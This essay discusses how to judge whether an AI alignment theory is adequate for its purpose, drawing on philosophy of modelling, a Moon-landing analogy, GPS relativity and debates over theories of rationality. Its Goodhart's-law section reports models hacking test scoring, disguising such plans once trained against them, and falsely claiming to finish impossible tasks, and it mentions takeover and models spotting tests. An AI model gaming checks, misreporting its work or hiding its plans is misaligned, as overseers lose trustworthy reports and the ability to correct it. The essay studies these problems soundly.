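# How to judge whether a theory of AI alignment is good enough

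## What an alignment theory is and what it may be used for

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what its makers or users intend. An alignment theory is a general account of how people can direct an AI system at an intended goal, and when the attempt fails. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the subject back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better make certain that a machine's built-in purpose is the one "which we really desire".

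Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when a few researchers used it in writing about highly advanced future systems. Academics and companies then applied it more widely, and Jha and colleagues now distinguish three ideals that it covers. Task reliability means that a system competently does what its developers want. Social judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. Takeover avoidance, the oldest of the three, means that a powerful system does not pursue outcomes that its developers would reject but could not prevent. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a language model to "hallucinate" less (state fewer falsehoods as fact) makes it more reliable and may reduce the misinformation it spreads. A researcher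 who fears takeover may still object unless the training comes with specific countermeasures, because a more competent system could also be better at deceiving its overseers.

In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defined alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. He then asked which humans, on what topics, and what "want" means. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had earlier distinguished five things a system might be aligned to: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. What a system does may also differ from what, if anything, it aims at. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis by more than a hundred conference participants, gives a common definition that covers goals, values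 and behaviour, but notes that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Much current research therefore uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Researchers can test a theory about behaviour directly against evidence, but to test a theory about goals they must first explain what it means for a trained network to have a goal.

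The difficulty comes from how developers make these systems. They start with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, with adjustable numbers called weights that set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they then train it. In "pre-training", an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In "post-training", developers refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises outputs that they do not. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Developers do not write the intended goal into the model at any stage, but reward signs of it and then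 examine the resulting model.

### Theory, technique and test

An alignment technique, such as RLHF, is a concrete method for making a given AI system behave as intended, or for checking that it does. A test checks a particular system and produces a result. It may be a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, or a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Ji and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023 between "forward" alignment, which aims to produce aligned systems through training, and "backward" alignment, which evaluates and governs them. An alignment theory consists of claims about how such methods work across a range of systems, which may include some that nobody has built, but it does not itself align, evaluate or govern any system.

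AI safety via debate illustrates the difference between a technique, a theory and a test. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda named after the study of how much computation a problem requires, describes AI systems arguing against each other in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. This is meant to let people reward the right behaviour on questions too hard for them to judge unaided. The training procedure is the technique. The theory concerns the conditions under which the game settles into a desirable pattern of play, when a protocol of this sort provably cannot work, and how large the remaining error can be. Experimenters could test debate by choosing questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, then counting the judge's correct verdicts.

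Success in one of these does not carry over to the others. A high count of correct verdicts is evidence about those debaters on those questions. A proof covers every case in which its assumptions hold, but it does not establish whether they hold for any real debater. UK AISI considers every debate protocol so far insufficient in at least some way. A theory is needed as well as tests because tests cover only a sample of settings. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that a model can do well on the measure it was trained on and yet act unsafely in a different setting, for instance when the inputs change or an adversary supplies the worst possible prompt. Any claim about untested settings requires some general account of why the method worked in the tested ones.

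Such accounts usually start from drastic simplifications. Irving compares these to the physicist's spherical cow and calls them "deliberately, usefully wrong". The theorist isolates one feature of a messy system, proves something about it, and then checks whether the insight still holds in the full system.

### Safety engineering, target selection and alignment theory

In December 2015, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that was trying to describe sound reasoning from first principles, published *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. The post uses an analogy to distinguish alignment theory from two other kinds of safety work. In the analogy, a civilisation that has learned to fly before inventing calculus wants to land people on the Moon.

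Soares defines alignment theory as the study of how one could, in principle, steer a powerful AI system to a chosen goal. In a Moon mission, this corresponds to working out a path from the Earth to the chosen landing spot. Safety engineering and target selection are separate tasks. Safety engineering keeps the vehicle from killing its crew, for example by making sure that the rocket's materials can withstand the launch with a good margin. In AI, it might ensure that a system fails gracefully when an adversary feeds it misleading input. Target selection means choosing where on the Moon to land, and in AI it means asking what one should use a powerful system for.

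The early questions of an alignment theory look odd to an engineer. In Soares's analogy with rocketry, one such question is at what angle and speed one would have to fire a cannonball to put it into a stable orbit, if the Earth were a perfect sphere without an atmosphere. The engineer will object that nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons. He may also ask what exactly goes wrong on board if nobody invents calculus, and whether the pilot will fail to add up his course corrections in time. Soares answers that the problem arises earlier, when the planners approve a trajectory that they believe leads to the Moon but that will take the rocket somewhere else. On this view, an alignment theory is useful before launch because it gives people good grounds for concluding that a design will go where they aim it.

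Soares himself held that one cannot separate safety engineering from the engineering of capable systems. Target selection has had less attention than the analogy might suggest it needs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, argues that the question of whose values AI should follow remains under-examined. RLHF also blurs the line between choosing a target and steering towards it. The Moon's position does not depend on the navigators' calculations, but a model that learns from people's approval gets its target from the same signal that steers it. If the model ends up flattering its users, it seems fair to say either that its developers chose the wrong target, which was approval, or that they chose the right one, which was honest help, and missed.

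The division is still useful for judging theories because it limits what we can reasonably demand of them. Celestial mechanics is not flawed just because it does not determine where a spacecraft should land. Likewise, an alignment theory that explains how to direct a system at a goal has not failed if it leaves open which goal is good, although a good outcome requires answering both questions.

### Four purposes

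A theory can help clarify concepts. Entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty, made information much easier to study, and UK AISI suspects that some intuitive notions in AI security could be made precise in a similar way.

An alignment theory can help developers design a system. For example, if a theorem shows the conditions under which a debate favours honest answers, developers can try to build a training game that meets those conditions.

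Researchers can use an alignment theory to predict how a given system will behave. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of scaling laws, regularities that let researchers estimate a network's error at the end of training from its size, data and computing power before training it.

An alignment theory can also help certify that a system is safe to use. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched how debate might support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

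Clarifying concepts is a conceptual purpose, and someone can achieve it without building anything. The other three are engineering purposes, where someone has or is designing a particular system and needs the theory to decide what to do with it.

The engineering examples are all weaker than they may sound. Scaling laws predict a model's error rate, but a low error rate does not show whether the model will behave as intended in use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a broader predictive theory is coming, a "mechanics" of learning whose first-principles calculations closely match measurements. Such a mechanics might become part of an alignment theory, but someone would still have to connect the quantities it predicts with the behaviour people care about. As for certification, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the debate sketch among work on alignment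 safety cases by government institutes, research groups and companies, and notes that none of the work it cites on the subject had been formally peer reviewed.

Nguyen divides the field slightly differently, separating conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (results that other people can reproduce, predict and explain) and operational rigour (systems that perform reliably). He counts prediction as science, whereas this report counts it as engineering because it is about predicting the behaviour of a system that someone may be about to use. His more important claim, a historical one, is that reliable machines in aeronautics follow from theory that engineers understand well, while modern AI researchers rely on operational rigour in place of understanding that nobody yet has. They build systems, measure them, keep what scores well and build again. Medicine also produces reliable results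 with only partial knowledge of the mechanisms.

Building and measuring has brought AI this far, so a sceptic may fairly ask why engineers need an alignment theory. The method depends on measurements tracking what people want and on mistakes showing up while there is still time to correct them, and both are harder to ensure in alignment.

### Goodhart's law and late discovery

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose the manager of a telephone helpline notices that her best staff finish the most calls in an hour, and starts to pay everyone by the number of calls they finish. The staff soon learn to cut callers short, and a few hang up on them. The count rises while fewer callers get help, so it is no longer the sign of good work that it was before she tied pay to it.

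The count of calls was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that one cannot measure directly. Training optimises models against proxies on an enormous scale, so the law applies to it quite strongly. Nguyen's example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to put agreement with the user above the truth. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a case in which an AI system found weaknesses in how its developer scored its programming work, stated "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the model to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. The visible plans had been a useful sign of cheating, but they became less useful once the developer trained against them.

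More recent models still do this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues grant that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they are concerned about harder tasks, where a false result may look as good as a true one.

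The other condition was that mistakes show up in time. A scale model or load test will usually show an engineer that a theory of bridges is wrong. Nobody can safely place a very capable AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so some failures may be discovered only after they have done harm. Testing the system beforehand is not enough either, because it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The problem is milder for many present-day faults, which developers find and correct after release, but it grows as systems become more capable.

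How good a theory of alignment needs to be is unsettled, and Irving describes two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, and a partial solution is dangerous because it creates false confidence. In "Basinland", training that starts near a good region of behaviour tends to settle there, and several partial solutions can add up to one that works. A rough theory might be good enough in Basinland but worse than none in Adversaria. Irving says nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the write-up of his talk adds that we could be in Basinland without knowing it.

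## Adequacy for a purpose, as distinct from truth

A theory that deliberately assumes something false, such as a reasoner with unlimited computing power, is not true, so anyone who wants to use it needs another standard to judge it by. Climate scientists and economists also build simplifications they know to be false into their models, and people still use the results to make decisions. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that an evaluator should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

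A simplification that does no harm to one of a model's results may ruin another, so the model's past success may have little relevance to a new purpose. Parker therefore worries that people will be overconfident, treating a model as confirmed because some of its results fit the observations and then trusting its other results too. She wrote mainly about models of natural and social systems, but she intends her definitions to cover other tools as well, and they can apply to an alignment theory with little change.

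### One use and a class of uses

Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something. A tool is adequate for a purpose in a single instance if and only if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate for that purpose in that instance, even if she would often go wrong when using it in a similar way to explain other changes in the climate.

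Parker's other definition, which is about reliability, says that a tool is adequate for a purpose across a class of uses if and only if its users are very likely to achieve the purpose in uses of that class. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the surge at certain places on the coast will exceed a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for this purpose if they are very likely to predict correctly whenever they use it by their usual method and in their usual circumstances, which include a climate like today's and a power supply for their computers. Parker sets no figure for "very likely" because the required likelihood depends partly on how much is at stake.

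Developers who release an AI system need a theory that is adequate across a class of uses. Suppose a theory of training implied that a chatbot would not flatter its users, and the chatbot did not. The theory was adequate for that one prediction, but the prediction could have come true by luck. Parker thinks that when a tool succeeds almost every time over a wide range of uses, luck is an unlikely explanation, and it is more plausible that the tool has properties that systematically help.

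Adequacy across a class depends on what would happen if people used the tool in that way. The storm-surge model could be adequate even if nobody ever ran it. Likewise, an alignment theory can already be adequate or inadequate for systems that nobody has built, although finding out which may be very hard.

### What adequacy depends on

On Parker's account, a model that is adequate for a purpose must suit its user, the user's method and the background circumstances, as well as match its target, the part of the world it represents. A delicate physical model may be useless for teaching because vibrations in the room disturb it. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex for its users to find the explanation they want. A simplification in a forecasting model may amplify common errors in forecasters' estimates of the starting conditions, although the same model would forecast well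 from better estimates. Similarly, an alignment theory may be true but useless for certifying a system, because using it requires developers to measure a quantity inside a neural network that nobody can measure accurately.

Representational accuracy, the degree to which a model matches its target, is simpler to assess than adequacy for a purpose. An evaluator can check accuracy one feature at a time, and an accurate model should fit good observations wherever people test it. Adequacy is harder to check in parts, because large errors in one component may be harmless if another component cancels them. An evaluator who looks at the first component alone cannot tell whether its errors count against the model.

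*Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) extends the account to data with the example of a rain gauge. Wind makes the gauge collect too little rain. Suppose a meteorologist adds up a year of readings and gets a total within 8% of the true rainfall. Uncorrected, her data are adequate for an estimate to within 10%, but not to within 5%. With wind records and a reliable equation for the loss, she may be able to correct the readings and reach 5% with the same data. Even enormous inaccuracies sometimes do not matter. A method of dating rocks may be wrong by several million years and still show whether the dinosaurs died out at the time of an asteroid impact, if it misdates both events by the same amount.

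Other mismatches disqualify a model at once. Parker mentions a climate model whose ocean is a slab with no internal motion, so it cannot be used to learn how the ocean's motion will change. Soares, in his MIRI post on the Moon analogy, made a similar complaint about the theories of rational agents that existed in 2015. They assumed that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This assumption does little harm when studying a bet on a coin toss, but it makes the theories useless for working out how a machine should act on a calculation it has not had time to finish, because a logically omniscient agent would already know the result.

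### Empirical adequacy

Adequacy for a purpose differs from "empirical adequacy", a term philosophers have long used. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, call a theory empirically adequate if most of its empirical claims, or the central ones, are at least approximately correct. Bas van Fraassen's well-known definition is stricter, requiring a theory to be right in everything it implies about observable objects, but neither definition mentions a purpose.

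Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright argue that people often do not need an empirically adequate theory, one that is right about everything observable, either to understand the world or to manage it. They cite the econometrician David Hendry, who recommends forecasting with models that have many false consequences in parts of the economy where causes change often and unpredictably. These models catch up quickly after a change, so their forecasts of the chosen quantities are good enough. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright compare insisting on empirical adequacy to buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread, when a bread knife costs less and cuts bread better.

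Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright propose that a theory be "right (enough) about those facts that it needs to get right" for the job. They admit this is trivial, but it makes people ask which facts those are. The user of a partly wrong theory must still find out which of its predictions to trust. They advise relying on long experience with similar cases, building prototypes, overbuilding in case of error and checking repeatedly. This is sound advice for bridges and most present-day software, but nobody has long experience with an AI system more capable than any before it.

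### Objections to Parker's account

One objection is that the standard is too demanding. Evaluators may often be unable to establish whether a climate model can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. Katzav therefore proposed in 2014 that they ask only whether its results are "real possibilities", roughly, outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that it is easier to show that a model is adequate for it. Evaluators who cannot settle whether a model is adequate for one purpose can look for a related, less demanding one. This reply works as a defence of her account, but it is of limited help in alignment. A theory may well be adequate for showing that a certain kind of deception is possible, which is worth knowing, but developers deciding whether to release a system also need to know how likely the deception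 is.

Other critics may find the account too narrow, because scientists sometimes want only an accurate description. Parker answers that accurate description can itself be a purpose. This seems right, but it makes the account less informative. Almost any aim now counts as a purpose, so the account mainly requires people to state their aim.

When a faithful model fails because of a careless user or a poor method, Parker would call it inadequate only for that kind of use. Even that may seem unfair, but she does not assume that the remedy is to change the model, and it may be better to improve the method.

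The last objection is that Parker's account hides the importance of accuracy. On this view, practical constraints will disappear as computers improve, and the most faithful models will serve nearly every purpose. Parker agrees that faithful models are often desirable, but she expects some reasons for preferring simpler ones to persist, such as the limits of human understanding. Scientists also have to work with today's tools and constraints. Still, the objection has some merit when people do not yet know what they will use a model for, because an accurate model is more likely to suit an unforeseen purpose.

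### Makers who do not know their users

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (2026), Wallis raises a problem for Bokulich and Parker's account of data. She argues that adequacy for a purpose can fail to be a good evaluative tool when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them. If the makers of a dataset do not know what others will do with it, they have no particular purpose to judge it against. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of genetic data from communities of microbes.

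Bokulich and Parker discuss the reuse of data. A meteorologist who knows the true rainfall from another source can use a rain gauge's faulty readings to estimate the wind, which the person who set out the gauge may never have intended. Bokulich and Parker allow an evaluator to ask what range of purposes a dataset is adequate for, and they note that its history can matter for later use. One could therefore let users judge whether the data are adequate, as long as the makers record how they produced the data and the users know enough to judge.

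Wallis's challenge concerns data, but people who write alignment theories for future systems face a more extreme version of the same problem. Soares wrote in 2015 that AI systems smarter than humans might be many decades away and might not closely resemble any existing software. A theorist who accepts this does not know the target in any detail, and does not know who will use the theory, how they will train their systems or how much time they will have for checking. The theorist knows at most one of the things that adequacy depends on, which is the purpose.

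Soares saw an advantage in working at this distance, because a sufficiently abstract theory might apply to a wide variety of future systems. On Parker's account this is only a potential advantage. Someone will later have to establish that a given system meets the theory's assumptions, and the adequacy of the theory for that system depends on this step as well. (How far people can build on an abstract theory before errors overwhelm it is a separate dispute.)

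Theorists can state their assumptions in terms that a developer can check later, even before the systems exist. For example, a theorem about debate between AI systems might hold only if the human judge gets fewer than one in a hundred simple questions wrong. A developer can measure that error rate. If the theorem instead requires that the systems "reason ideally", the developer may have no way to find out whether it applies to her systems.

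### Newton, Einstein and the Moon

Soares raised the question of adequacy, though not under that name, when he asked whether Newton's theory of gravity is enough for attempting a Moon landing or whether people must first develop general relativity, Einstein's more accurate theory. He remarked that nobody needs a perfect understanding of gravity to run a space programme. He did not work out the answer, but a rough one takes only a little arithmetic.

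Near a body of mass M, relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about GM/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, r is the distance from the centre of the body and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, GM is 3.99 × 10¹⁴ m³/s². With r equal to the Earth's radius, 6.37 × 10⁶ m, and c² equal to 8.99 × 10¹⁶ m²/s²,

GM/(rc²) ≈ (3.99 × 10¹⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶ × 8.99 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

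The Moon is about 3.84 × 10⁸ m away, and this fraction of the distance is about 0.3 m.

That figure shows the size of the correction, but how far a spacecraft would miss also depends on how much small errors at departure grow during the flight. A spacecraft leaves a low orbit for the Moon at about 10.9 km/s, just below the speed needed to escape the Earth. According to Newton's formula for elliptical orbits, each extra metre per second at that point carries it about 4,000 km further out. A relative error of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the speed is about 8 millionths of a metre per second, which moves the far end of the orbit by about 30 m. If the landing zone is a kilometre wide, Newton's theory is good enough. An engine error of one centimetre per second would move the far end of the orbit over a thousand times as much.

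Satellite navigation is the usual example of an everyday technology that needs relativity. Each Global Positioning System (GPS) satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock, and a receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using the signal's delay. According to GPS World's *Inside the box*, the satellite's speed makes its clock lose about 7 microseconds a day, while the weaker gravity at its height makes the clock gain about 45. The physicist Neil Ashby (Physics Today, 2002) gives the correction for the net effect as 4.4645 parts in ten billion. Over a day this comes to 38.6 microseconds, in which light travels 11.6 km. Ashby concludes that one day's uncorrected clock errors would cause navigational errors of more than 11 km.

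GPS World starts from nearly the same numbers and disagrees. The 11 km is an error in the measured distance to each satellite. If all the satellites had identical circular orbits, every distance would be wrong by the same amount. A receiver already solves for one such common error, because its own clock is inaccurate, so it would absorb the relativistic error too and still find its position. But people who use GPS for the time expect it to be accurate to 100 nanoseconds, and after a day it would be wrong by about 380 times that. The real orbits are also slightly elliptical, which makes each satellite's clock run fast and slow at different times. In a typical case, this leaves distance errors of up to about 15 m, which a hiker might not mind but which are far too large for a system meant to give positions to within about a metre.

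GPS World's analysis seems the more careful of the two, and it shows more clearly that adequacy depends on purpose. Uncorrected clocks could be adequate for finding a village, inadequate for finding a doorway and hopeless for synchronising a laboratory. Similarly, people could use Newton's theory to reach the Moon and then need Einstein's to run their clocks. Ashby, in *The global positioning system, relativity, and extraterrestrial navigation*, expects that future space explorers will need relativistic corrections to distribute the time.

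Knowing that relativity was the better theory did not settle how to use it. When engineers launched the first satellite with a caesium clock in 1977, they expected to need a relativistic correction but were unsure of its size and even its sign. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* reports that some people doubted it was needed at all. The engineers therefore built in a correction they could switch on later, and let the clock run without it for about 20 days. The clock gained 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of the prediction. Kaiser's *Secret Clocks* recounts that the argument about how best to include relativity still lasted for nearly a decade. According to Physics Today, Ashby found that the official correction omitted a small effect of the Earth's rotation, and eight years passed before the specifications changed.

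### Where the comparison with alignment fails

We can be confident that Newton's theory is good enough for a Moon landing because we can use relativity to calculate its error. Similarly, a physicist who treats the Earth as a perfect sphere knows what she has left out and can calculate how much it matters. Alignment researchers have no better theory with which to calculate the error in theirs. If they treat a trained neural network as an agent with one fixed goal, they may not know how large the resulting error is, or whether it makes the system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

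Another way to learn the size of a theory's error is to measure it. People relied on Newton's theory for two centuries before Einstein and knew from observation how well it worked. Astronomers even noticed that Mercury strays slightly from its predicted path long before anyone could explain why. Alignment researchers can likewise compare a theory's predictions with the behaviour of existing AI systems.

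An alignment theory is harder to judge when researchers want to apply it to systems unlike those they have measured. Parker discusses a similar case, a computer model that predicts how radioactive material would spread after an accident at a nuclear reactor. Nobody wants to wait for an accident to test the model. Scientists can test it on other materials released in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success gives only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. The scientists at least know to worry about the hills. In alignment, the important difference may be an ability that earlier systems lacked, and researchers may not know in advance what it is or when it will appear.

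### The form of a success criterion

People who ask whether a theory is good enough should therefore state the purpose, the error they will tolerate, the range of conditions and how they will know the error. The purpose and the conditions under which someone will pursue it come from Parker's definition. The tolerated error includes how far a result may be from the truth and how often users may fail. If the world resembles Irving's "Adversaria", a low average failure rate would be poor protection, so the criterion would have to limit the worst case.

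A theory can be adequate even if nobody knows how large its error is, just as a bridge can be strong enough before anyone has tested it. But people deciding whether to rely on the theory need evidence that it is adequate, so a criterion for their use has to specify what evidence would be enough.

When a theory has a conceptual purpose, we may not be able to state the tolerable error as a number. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright describe the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, in which he moved nickels and dimes around a checkerboard. Even when he moved a coin only if at least two thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind, the coins ended up in separate neighbourhoods. The model shows that mild preferences could lead to strong segregation, though it predicts nothing about any real city. To show that possibility, it needs to be roughly right about how people might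 choose where to live, but it can be wrong about nearly everything else.

An engineering purpose allows a stricter criterion. For example, a theory might predict how often a coding system will claim to have finished an impossible task. A developer might require it to predict the rate for her next model to within five percentage points, for similar tasks and for users who are not trying to provoke bad behaviour. She could measure the error by comparing the predictions with the actual rates on tasks that the theorist has never seen. She would still have to show that these tasks are a fair measure of honesty, but the theory could clearly pass or fail.

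Now suppose she wants to use the same theory for research tasks so difficult that no reviewer can tell a real result from a false one. The purpose and the tolerated error can stay the same, but nobody can count the false claims any more, so she has no measured rate to compare with the prediction. The theory may still be accurate to within five points, but she has no good reason to rely on it unless she finds some other kind of evidence.

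## How precise a theory must be to build on

A general theory of rational agents might supply some of that evidence. If people knew exactly how a good reasoner pursues a goal, a developer could draw conclusions about a system whose work she can no longer check. In September 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone would find such an exact theory, and he called the contrary attitude "realism about rationality". The phrase started a long argument, including over what the disagreement was. That is why the title of a page on the researcher Issa Rice's wiki, *Something like realism about rationality*, includes the words "something like".

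### Momentum and reproductive fitness

Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or reproductive fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is roughly how well an organism does at leaving descendants. Biologists need the concept, but they cannot write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because the examples we have, in animals and in neural networks, are messy, and so are the concepts people reason with.

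Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the contrast was mistaken. Momentum has no clear definition in some of the curved spacetimes of general relativity, while biologists can define fitness fairly clearly as the expected number of descendants and use it in mathematical models. Ngo replied that one could equally define intelligence as expected performance on a broad set of tasks. That definition would specify what to measure without explaining how intelligence works.

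Such definitions exist. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, quote one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π.

A theory can be mathematical and still lack the precision that builders need. For example, the formula Σ_μ w_μ V_μ^π adds up how well an agent π does in each environment μ in a space of environments, with each result V_μ^π multiplied by that environment's weight w_μ. The formula is exact, but knowing it does not help anyone predict what a particular agent will do next.

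Ngo later decided that the real disagreement was about how much we can learn about the systems we worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. One such limit is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Ngo suspected that "perfect rationality" makes no more sense than "perfect fitness". Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, partly agreed, but said that his field had inherited the ideal from decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its environment and has to be larger than it. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it has to reason about something larger than itself.

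Demski also thought that Ngo's question mattered less than it seemed. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but he still wanted a theory of it, just as biologists wanted a theory of evolution.

### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then restated the case against highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's programme of describing sound reasoning from first principles. His version did not use the word "realism".

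Shah starts from the idea that groups of people build complicated things using layers of abstraction, each of which lets someone work without thinking about the layer beneath. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can assume she will get the sum. In C, she has to remember that an ordinary whole number usually cannot exceed about 2.1 billion, and that adding past the limit can give a wrong answer. But she still doesn't need to know how the processor adds two binary digits. Reliable layers matter even more in a large group, because its members cannot explain every exception to each other.

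Shah argues that a layer can support others only if its predictions are extremely exact. To illustrate with figures that are not his, suppose a program relies 10,000 times on a rule that holds 99% of the time, and that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The chance that the rule never fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a failure is practically certain. If the rule instead fails once in a billion uses, the chance of any failure is about 10,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 100,000. A rule that holds 99% of the time may therefore be excellent advice for someone who applies it once but useless as a foundation.

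Shah then claims that a theory of rationality will not be exact enough to build on. He expects it to be about as precise as historians' theories of why England had an industrial revolution when other countries did not. People can use a theory like that to draw conclusions one step away from it. For example, someone who understands natural selection can work out that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. That inference fits in a sentence, but it would be very hard to explain a search engine using only logic gates, the simple circuits that make up a processor. Engineers could still build one because the layers between the gates and the search engine are reliable.

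Shah thought, "with weak confidence", that an advanced AI system is at least two steps removed from MIRI's theories, so its developers could learn little from them. He accepted that researchers could learn more about ideal agents, and somewhat accepted that this would help them build systems they understand better. But he did not accept that this would happen in time to affect real systems.

### Building on inexact theories

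Daniel Filan, an AI researcher and former MIRI intern, looked for counterexamples in companies and governments. Business schools teach rough theories of management, and advice based on them seems to make firms in developing countries more productive. The founders of the United States drew on a theory of liberty that was far from exact. Shah replied that companies and governments are only one level above the theories behind them, and Filan admitted that they are not reliable enough to meet a strict standard of security.

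Shah's reply would be stronger if he had explained how to count levels. A constitution, the courts that interpret it and the contracts people sign because they trust the courts could be three levels or one. Unless people agree on how to count beforehand, a defender of Shah's claim can dismiss any counterexample by saying it was only one level up.

Demski took his counterexample from biology. The theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives, builds on reproductive fitness. In the theory's simplest form, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. Shah had allowed for such cases, saying that an abstraction may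 need a complicated input as long as people can estimate it well in practice and then get exact predictions. For a theory of rationality, the inputs would presumably include a trained network's goals, and nobody yet knows how to estimate those.

Engineers can also design a layer to survive faults in the layer beneath. Filan pointed out that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. Suppose nine independent copies of the 99% rule vote on each use. The majority is wrong only if at least five copies fail at once, which happens about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ of the time, so the chance of any failure in 10,000 uses falls to about 1 in 8,000. A fairly inexact layer can therefore support others if its faults are random and engineers have planned for them. But the errors in a theory are often systematic. If a theory wrongly treats trained networks as having one fixed goal, nine systems designed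 with its help may all share the mistake.

### Few assumptions instead of high accuracy

Demski objected that overall accuracy is the wrong standard for safety. In computer security, he said, people become confident in a system by finding an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. They do not usually need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relied on one would probably be less secure.

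The arithmetic supports Demski's view. If an argument has five assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. That limit holds even if the system later acts 10,000 times, provided the assumptions cover all of those actions.

Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. Someone who starts from an imprecise theory of rationality will find it hard even to state such assumptions, because the system lies at least one level above the theory, and nearly impossible to be very confident in them. This is a good answer for assumptions about what goes on inside a network. It is hard to see how anyone could now justify 99% confidence in even the single assumption that training has given a model no aim beyond its task. The answer is weaker against assumptions that a developer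 can check directly, such as a limit on how often human judges make mistakes. Demski's form of argument may work well with these assumptions, whatever theory suggested them.

Demski agreed with Shah that the question dividing them was whether any theory of rationality is precise enough to support several layers of abstraction.

### Knowing the size of the error

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Issa Rice (posting as riceissa, 2020) tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. He defined a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. This is convenient, but it makes part of Shah's argument, that imprecise theories cannot scale to two levels, true by definition. People still have to find out which theories are precise.

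David Manheim, who later worked with Rice on the subject, objected to the definition for another reason. He thinks every added level of abstraction loses some predictive power, even when the theory beneath it is exact. Physicists can move between quantum theory and Newton's because they understand both well enough to know how much precision they lose. Manheim contrasts this with economics, where behavioural economists have a more realistic picture of people than the traditional model of the perfectly rational consumer, but cannot calculate how the errors in their picture affect a whole market. He therefore thinks economists are better off with the traditional model, which they know is unrealistic, because they can at least begin to estimate its error.

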